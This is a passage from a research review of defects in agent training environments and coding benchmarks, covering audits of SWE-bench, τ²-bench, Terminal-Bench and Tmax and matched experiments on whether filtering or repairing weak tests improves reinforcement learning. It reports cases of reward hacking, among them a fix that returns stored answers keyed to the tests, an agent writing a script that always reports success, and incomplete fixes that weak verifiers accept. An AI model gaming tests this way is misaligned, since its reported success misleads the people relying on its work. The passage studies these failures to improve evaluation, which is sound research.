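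SWE-smith is also partly generated. Its builders insert bugs into real software, and a model writes the bug reports. Rajan examined 873 rewarded attempts that differed from the official fix and had one model judge 60 of them wrong, or 6.9% (95% interval 5.4% to 8.7%). A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 but called 32 others wrong, so the rate could be anywhere from 6.4%, counting only fixes both models called wrong, to 10.5%, counting fixes either model called wrong. No person labeled these cases. One wrong fix checked for the random numbers used by the tests and returned stored answers, while another skipped the exact input that the test checks.

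*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides a small human-checked sample of wholly generated tasks. An agent first explored six desktop programs, including a presentation editor and an email program, and GPT-5 then wrote tasks based on the functions and documents available in each. Human evaluators checked 144 of these tasks, sampled across the six programs and three rounds of training.

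Xue and colleagues found 8 invalid tasks, or 5.6% of their sample. Most had ambiguous instructions or missing information, or asked for something the program can't do. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 11%. Xue and colleagues describe the check as a human evaluation, but they don't say who the evaluators were or how often the evaluators agreed.

This sample was checked for whether tasks are meaningful and can be carried out, not for errors in the reward, which comes from an LLM judge. Xue and colleagues report that the judge agrees with people on 93% of attempts, but in separate results for four agents, only 42% to 82% of the attempts it passed were real successes. Many of the tasks are simple, such as renaming a slide, so the 5.6% may not apply to long terminal tasks with dozens of requirements.

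The impossible-task rates given earlier for *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* and for the environments of Wang, Xu and colleagues are somewhat higher, at about 8% to 14%. All these figures mainly measure unsolvable tasks and are much less informative about weak tests.

Rajan cites an audit of 1,968 terminal tasks that looked for weak tests more directly. Agents tried to earn the reward without doing the work and succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16.4%. A language model confirmed the successes, and people checked 49 of the environments. The published summary combines generated and human-written tasks, so the rate for generated tasks alone could differ.

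### Benchmarks curated by people

Human-curated benchmarks are a useful baseline because their builders usually spend much more time on each task, but they still contain many defects. The table gives the rates that auditors found, though the audits differ too much in how they selected tasks and defined defects for a simple ranking.

| Benchmark and auditor | Tasks examined | How the auditor selected them | Defective |
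|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI | 138 of 500 | o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | 82 (59%) |
| SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them | 200 or 249 (27% or 34% of all 731) |
| Agents' Last Exam, *Veritas* | 82 | Public tasks that run without a display | 27 (33%) |
| τ²-bench, *Veritas* | 146 | Airline and banking tasks | 57 (39%) |
| DeepSWE, *Veritas* | 106 of 113 | Reference solution passed reliably | 36 (34%) |
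| Terminal-Bench 4.0, *Veritas* | 33 of 66 | Reference solution worked in the auditors' setup | 6 (18%) |
| TB-Science 0.1, *Veritas* | 39 of 70 | Reference solution worked in the auditors' setup | 3 (8%) |

#### OpenAI's audits

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software-repair tasks that passed a review of 1,699 candidates, each examined by three experts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new review of 138 of these tasks. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. The review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests accept only one way of implementing the fix, in 18.8% they check behavior that the description doesn't mention, and 5.1% have other problems.

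The 59.4% defect rate doesn't apply to the full benchmark, because OpenAI reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed. If all the other tasks were sound, 82 of the 500 (16.4%) would be defective. This is a minimum for the faults the engineers looked for. Reviewing only tasks that o3 often failed also makes weak tests hard to find.

Rajan looked for weak tests in the same benchmark. He asked a model to write fixes that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran these and the official fix on the same inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a fix that passed but behaved differently from the official one for 11 of 49 tasks (22%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 36%). Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 58% of tasks on average over three runs. The rate depends heavily on which model writes the fixes.

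Rajan's rates are probably higher than the true share of tasks that accept wrong work, because a fix can behave differently from the official one and still be acceptable. The rates fall to 8% and 22% if we count only differences on cases described in the bug report. The 49 tasks also may not represent the whole benchmark, since they were the first usable ones in the dataset and came from just two projects.

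OpenAI also found that a mined task can be defective even if a model solves it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter that the task description never mentions, but GPT-5.2 had memorized it from the software's release notes. A solver filter would have kept this task, even though an agent that had not memorized the parameter would have little chance of passing.

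OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Investigator agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately, and they judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates from these results that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

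Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. If 5% of those were also broken, the total would rise by about three percentage points. The reviewers also disagreed about weak tests, which were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers but 4.1% according to the agents.

SWE-bench Pro's maintainers later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), which took 404 hours of engineering work. Some of those changes may have improved tasks that were already usable, so 66% isn't a defect rate. The repaired version still has weak tests. Rajan had a model attack 100 sampled tasks, and for 23 of them the model found fixes that passed the tests but behaved differently (95% interval about 16% to 32%).

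#### The Veritas audit

*Veritas* tested official verifiers with solutions that its researchers had reason to consider right or wrong. For Agents' Last Exam, a language model read about 43,000 lines of verifier code and reported 723 possible defects. A second model tried to refute each one, and 158 survived. The researchers ran counterexamples for 70 of these and got a clear result for 38, confirming 36 as real defects. The 36 defects affected 27 of the 82 tasks.

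The true number of faulty tasks is probably higher, and would be 62 of the 82 if every defect that survived refutation is real. Nearly all the tests with clear results confirmed the suspected defect, but some kinds of defects were harder to test, so the same rate may not apply to the rest. In one confirmed case, the verifier checks five totals in a database but never checks which customer made each transaction, so it gives full marks to a solution that assigns every transaction to an unknown customer.

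For τ²-bench, in which agents handle customer requests, the researchers removed one step from the correct solution or changed one detail. The verifier accepted at least one of these altered solutions on 33 of 146 tasks. On another 24, the correct solution makes no changes to the database, so the verifier couldn't distinguish the correct final database from an untouched one. An agent that does nothing receives full marks on 23 of these, a vacuous-verifier rate of 16% across all tasks. The agent might still need to explain to the customer why it can't make a change, but the verifier doesn't check this.

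The rates for Terminal-Bench and TB-Science are less precise. *Veritas* excluded half of the Terminal-Bench tasks because, in its setup, they had no working reference solution or didn't run at all. The published table counts 6 defective tasks out of 66, but the audit could have found defects in only 33, which makes the rate 18% (95% interval about 9% to 34%). For TB-Science, the rate is 3 of 39, or 8% (about 3% to 20%).

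These wrong solutions were also fairly crude. A program made them by changing numbers, removing records or cutting files short, regardless of what the tests check. More carefully chosen mistakes would probably reveal more weak tests.

For each DeepSWE task, the researchers removed one block of changes at a time from the reference fix. At least one incomplete version still earned full marks on 36 of 106 tasks (34%). This rate is close to that in *Arctic-SWE*, where 30% of mined training tasks had loose tests, even though people wrote DeepSWE's tests specifically to judge whether a solution works.

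Rajan found much lower rates for DeepSWE. A model that made a single attempt to attack each task found a passing fix with different behavior on 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. Among 1,344 passing solutions from the public leaderboard, a model review found 12 wrong ones, or 0.9%. Leaderboard agents are trying to solve the task and rarely produce the incomplete fixes that the tests would accept. The 0.9% is more relevant for comparing those agents' scores. The 34% better indicates the risk in reinforcement learning, where agents have far more chances to find an incomplete fix that passes.

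## Whether removing defective environments improves training

Training can work well on a collection with many defects. *Arctic-SWE* trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on R2E-Gym as released, although its auditing agent accepted only half of those tasks unchanged. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. Builders therefore disagree about how much filtering is worthwhile. The harm depends largely on the type of defect. Unsolvable tasks mostly waste compute, but weak verifiers reward the wrong behavior. In the most direct comparisons, models trained with stricter tests did better on new tasks.

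### The case against heavy filtering

Ivison and colleagues object mainly to filtering by solver attempts, which they consider expensive and likely to discard tasks that are sound but hard. They argue that unsolvable tasks never change the model, because their training procedure already drops any task on which all 32 attempts earn the same reward. Their released collection therefore still includes the tasks that their own model never solved.

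Dropped tasks still use compute. At each step, the model fails all 32 attempts at five to seven tasks, so 160 to 224 attempts contribute nothing to training, compared with 256 useful ones. Over 500 steps, that wastes 80,000 to 112,000 attempts. Filtering the 14,601 original tasks by giving a stronger model two attempts at each would take about 29,000 attempts, but each would use much more compute, and the small model would still fail many of the tasks that passed. Filtering makes more sense if many training runs will use the same collection.

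Easy tasks can waste even more compute than unsolvable ones. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model on *Endless Terminals*, it eventually solved most tasks on every attempt, and they had to drop those tasks too. By the end of training, each step took seven times as many attempts as the batch needed. The solver filter for *Endless Terminals* had kept even the tasks that o3 always solved.

### Why weak verifiers are different

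Training of this kind gives each attempt an advantage, a number that determines how strongly the model should repeat or avoid what it did. Yao and colleagues use a common formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ.

Here rᵢ is the reward for one attempt, r̄ is the mean reward for all attempts at the same task, and σ is the standard deviation of those rewards. A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the actions in an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If every attempt at an unsolvable task earns 0, the mean is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the task has no effect.

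If every reward is 0 or 1 and a share p of the attempts earn 1, those attempts have an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and the others have an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). The table shows invented results for eight attempts at the log-counting task.

| Verifier | Attempts that pass | Attempts that fail | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3 correct | 5 wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 |
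| Impossible to satisfy | None | 8 | None | 0 |
| Vacuous | All 8 | None | 0 | None |
| Weak | 3 correct, 3 wrong | 2 wrong | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Weak, on a harder version of the task | 1 wrong | 7 wrong | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Too strict | 2 correct | 4 correct, 2 wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 |

With the weak verifier, an agent that undercounts bob's failed logins gets the same advantage as one that counts them correctly. On the harder version, the only attempt the model learns to repeat is wrong, and it has the largest advantage in the table because the formula gives the most weight to rare successes. If a shortcut were the only one of 32 attempts to pass, its advantage would be 5.6.

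*Arctic-SWE* subtracts the mean but, by design, does not divide by σ, and Ivison and colleagues appear to do the same. Leaving out the division reduces the lone shortcut's advantage to 0.97, but training still reinforces the shortcut.

Dropping tasks on which every attempt gets the same score removes impossible tasks and tasks whose verifiers accept any attempt. It removes a task with a weak verifier only once every attempt passes, and by then the agent may have thoroughly learned the shortcut that the verifier allows.

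Yao and colleagues found such wrong rewards in recorded attempts at Tmax tasks. One task asks for a replacement for a program that compares software version numbers. The original program is faulty and reported success for every comparison the agent tried, including obviously false ones. The verifier checks only whether the replacement agrees with the original, so the agent wrote a script that always reports success and earned the full reward.

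Overly strict tests also push training in the wrong direction if some attempts pass. In another Tmax task, the agent must repair a Rust text-processing program. One attempt produced the right output but scored 0 because a test searches the code for "is_alphabetic" and the agent had used the similar function "is_ascii_alphabetic". If other attempts happened to use the expected function, training would favor them for a reason unrelated to the task.

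Some practically unsolvable tasks can also harm training. An agent that correctly guesses an unstated folder name in 5% of attempts has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts, and training then rewards the guess. Partial credit causes a similar problem, because attempts at an impossible task can earn different scores by satisfying different numbers of test conditions. An unsolvable task has no effect on training only if every attempt at it earns the same reward.

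### RIVER and its control runs

Yao and colleagues use a training recipe called RIVER to argue for filtering. They say the verifier determines which habits an agent learns, so its quality matters more than the number or variety of tasks. They used a judge and two solver attempts by GPT-5.4 to reduce Tmax to about 3,500 tasks. RIVER can also penalize repetition by lowering the advantage of any turn whose command and output both closely resemble those of an earlier turn.

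Four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters improved more, on average, when trained on the filtered tasks than when trained on the whole collection, although the filtered collection has less than 30% as many tasks. The average improvement over the untrained models was 106% larger on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of 100 terminal tasks, and 30% larger on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

The whole collection in this comparison was the original version of Tmax, before Ivison and colleagues repaired its tests. The result therefore doesn't show that filtering would improve on the current version.

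Yao and colleagues also took the scores for the original collection from the Tmax builders' report, not from new runs. They copied most of the training settings but ran the containers on their own machines, which may have affected the result. Ivison and colleagues found that a run could collapse after 300 steps on noisier infrastructure but continue smoothly to 1,000 on less noisy infrastructure.

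Percentages can also exaggerate small gains. In the current Tmax results, the 27-billion-parameter model improves by only 0.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so one extra point would make that gain more than four times as large. If the 106% and 30% are averages of the percentages for each model, a single small gain could greatly affect them.

A separate experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model controls for the number of tasks. Yao and colleagues first trained the model to imitate demonstrations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on either the filtered tasks or 3,500 random Tmax tasks. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

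| Training | Average score | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 12.5 | None |
| Random Tmax tasks | 17.7 | 5.2 |
| Full RIVER recipe | 19.4 | 6.9 |

The gain with RIVER is 33% larger, a difference of 1.7 points. This is about twice the standard error, but with only three seeds for each score, it could still be due to chance. The recipe did better on three of the benchmarks and slightly worse on the fourth, Terminal-Bench Pro (23.0 compared with 23.7).

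Some of the 1.7 points may come from the repetition penalty, because it isn't clear whether the run on random tasks included it. In another ablation by Yao and colleagues, the penalty noticeably improved the average score. A reward for checking results before finishing changed the agent's behavior but didn't raise scores. If the run on random tasks had no penalty, filtering alone probably added less than 1.7 points. The cleanest test would compare random and filtered tasks with no penalty in either run.

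The larger comparison probably leaves out the penalty. Yao and colleagues describe it as an ablation on environment quality and follow the Tmax training method closely. It therefore comes closer to isolating the filter's effect, but it doesn't control for the number of tasks.

The experiments also don't separate the effect of the judge from that of the solver filter. The random tasks include many that GPT-5.4 can't solve, and a much smaller model would usually fail all eight attempts at them. If training didn't replace these tasks, the model had fewer useful examples per step. RIVER's advantage could then come partly from wasting less compute, not from fewer wrong rewards.

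The experiments suggest that losing many sound tasks need not harm training much. Yao and colleagues trained a model on only about 800 of the filtered tasks, all in debugging or system administration, and tested it on about 300 held-out tasks from eight areas. It solved 49.2%, compared with 32.3% before reinforcement learning and 53.9% after training on all eight areas. About a quarter of the tasks gave almost 80% of the gain. A longer run, or a stronger model that quickly masters its training tasks, might need more tasks.

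### Repairing Tmax instead of shrinking it

After the RIVER results, Ivison and colleagues used the same fault labels to repair their collection, then trained Qwen 3.5 9B on the original and repaired versions to compare them. The table also includes the smaller collection that this model made for itself.

| Training tasks | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 20.5% |
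| Tmax before repair | 59.8% | 27.3% |
| Tmax after repair | 65.6% | 29.6% |
| About 3,100 tasks made by Qwen 3.5 9B | 62.0% | 27.3% |

Training on the repaired collection produced a 56% larger gain on Terminal-Bench Lite and a 34% larger gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Ivison and colleagues think the main reason is that agents found fewer shortcuts in the tests. If the reported margins of error are standard errors, the improvement is about two standard errors on Terminal-Bench Lite and at most one on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

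This comparison is more informative than RIVER's about the value of better tests, because the builders kept most of the tasks. But they also dropped 1,036 tasks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of repair. The smaller collection had less than a quarter as many tasks as the unrepaired one and did about as well, which suggests that quality can partly make up for quantity, at least in short runs.

The two groups now disagree less than they did in their original arguments. Ivison and colleagues still keep unsolved tasks and avoid solver filtering, but they no longer rely on training to deal with weak tests.

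### Matched runs in Arctic-SWE

*Arctic-SWE* gives the strongest evidence, because it trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with the same method and changed only the tasks or their tests. Training dropped a task as mastered once all eight attempts at it succeeded.

| Comparison | Tasks in each run | Mastered by step 250 | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the auditor accepted or rejected | 7,500 | 35.3% of accepted, 23.8% of rejected | Higher with accepted tasks at all five checkpoints |
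| Strengthened or original tests | 4,889 | 29.0% with strengthened, 40.9% with original | Higher with strengthened tests at every matched checkpoint |

To compare accepted and rejected tasks, the team matched the two sets by size and mix of source collections. All the tasks had passed the fail-to-pass check, so the difference between the sets shows the value of the audit beyond that check. The accepted set includes the 1,233 tasks with rewritten reports, so the result reflects some repair as well as filtering.

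This design probably overstates what a builder would gain by filtering. The control run used only tasks the auditor rejected, but an unfiltered collection would also contain accepted ones, which made up 42% of the tasks in this audit. A run on 7,500 tasks drawn at random would be a fairer comparison, and its score would probably fall between those of the other two runs.

The comparison of tests avoids this problem because both runs used the same 4,889 tasks, bug reports and containers. The auditor had originally labeled all of these tasks as having loose tests. The model trained with stricter tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the model trained with the original tests never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps.

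Yet the model trained with stricter tests seemed to learn less. By step 250, it had mastered 29.0% of its tasks, compared with 40.9% for the model trained with the original tests, a difference of about 580 tasks. *Arctic-SWE* interprets the difference as an estimate of how much of the apparent mastery was false. On that reading, almost three in ten of the tasks the second model seemed to have mastered were wrongly counted as mastered.

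That estimate is rough because the repairs could have made some tests too strict, which would also reduce mastery. This is unlikely to explain most of the difference, since tests that often rejected correct work would probably hurt performance on new tasks.

The two comparisons show that mastery during training is a poor indicator of task quality. Training on the tasks the auditor accepted raised both mastery and the held-out score, because the model spent less time on tasks it could not pass. Stricter tests lowered mastery but raised the held-out score, so choosing tests by mastery alone would have favored the looser ones.

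Yao and colleagues saw a similar conflict in an early run that used the unfiltered TermiGen collection and gave partial credit. Rewards rose on the training tasks and on similar held-out ones, but scores on outside benchmarks fell. They attribute this mainly to partial credit, which taught the agent to stop after passing some of the tests, so the run is less informative about weak verifiers than the matched runs are. The problem was smaller when the model was first trained on a wider range of demonstrations.

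Most of the comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* rely on one training run for each set of tasks. A lead at several checkpoints in one run is weaker evidence than a lead in several runs, because a lucky start could affect every checkpoint. The team also used SWE-bench Verified to choose which model version to report.

The benefit appears smaller in its full-length runs, which compare a model trained on R2E-Gym as released with one trained on the 7,500 accepted tasks from all three collections. The model trained on accepted tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified (65.0% compared with 62.0%), but it had no overall advantage on SWE-bench Pro, which the team kept for final testing. Both models scored 38.3% on the first version of that benchmark. On the second version, the model trained on accepted tasks scored slightly lower overall (59.7% compared with 60.5%) but higher on the Python tasks (68.1% compared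 with 64.8%). These runs also differ in the number of tasks and some training settings, so they don't contradict the matched results. They show that a gain from better data on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

### Differences between whole collections

Ivison and colleagues also applied their training method to twelve other collections, and none gave clearly better results than the repaired Tmax. Training on TerminalTraj and TermiGen, the two collections that GPT-5.4 rated below Tmax, produced the smallest gains on Terminal-Bench Lite.

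The match between cleanliness and training results is suggestive, but it rests on only three rated collections, and the cleanest of three would also train best a third of the time by chance. In addition, the judge rated Tmax before its repair, but the training comparison used the repaired version.

The collections also differ in size. Ivison and colleagues used 3,556 tasks from TermiGen and 5,138 from TerminalTraj, compared with 13,565 from Tmax. Size can't be the whole explanation, because LiteCoder's 602 tasks produced a larger gain than TermiGen or TerminalTraj, and the 37,484 tasks of Li and colleagues did not surpass Tmax.

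Subject matter may explain some of the gap. Tmax divides its tasks almost evenly among nine areas, while more than 60% of TerminalTraj is software engineering. But TermiGen is also fairly varied, and CLI-Gym, which gained more than TerminalTraj, focuses even more on software engineering.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the training gains either. In the tests with Gemini 3 Flash, TerminalTraj and TermiGen were slightly easier than Tmax but much harder than *Endless Terminals*, which still produced a larger gain on Terminal-Bench Lite. A single judge's ratings of all thirteen collections would show whether models generally improve more when trained on the cleaner ones. But the collections also differ in size, subject and difficulty, so this comparison would be weaker evidence than training on the same tasks with different tests.
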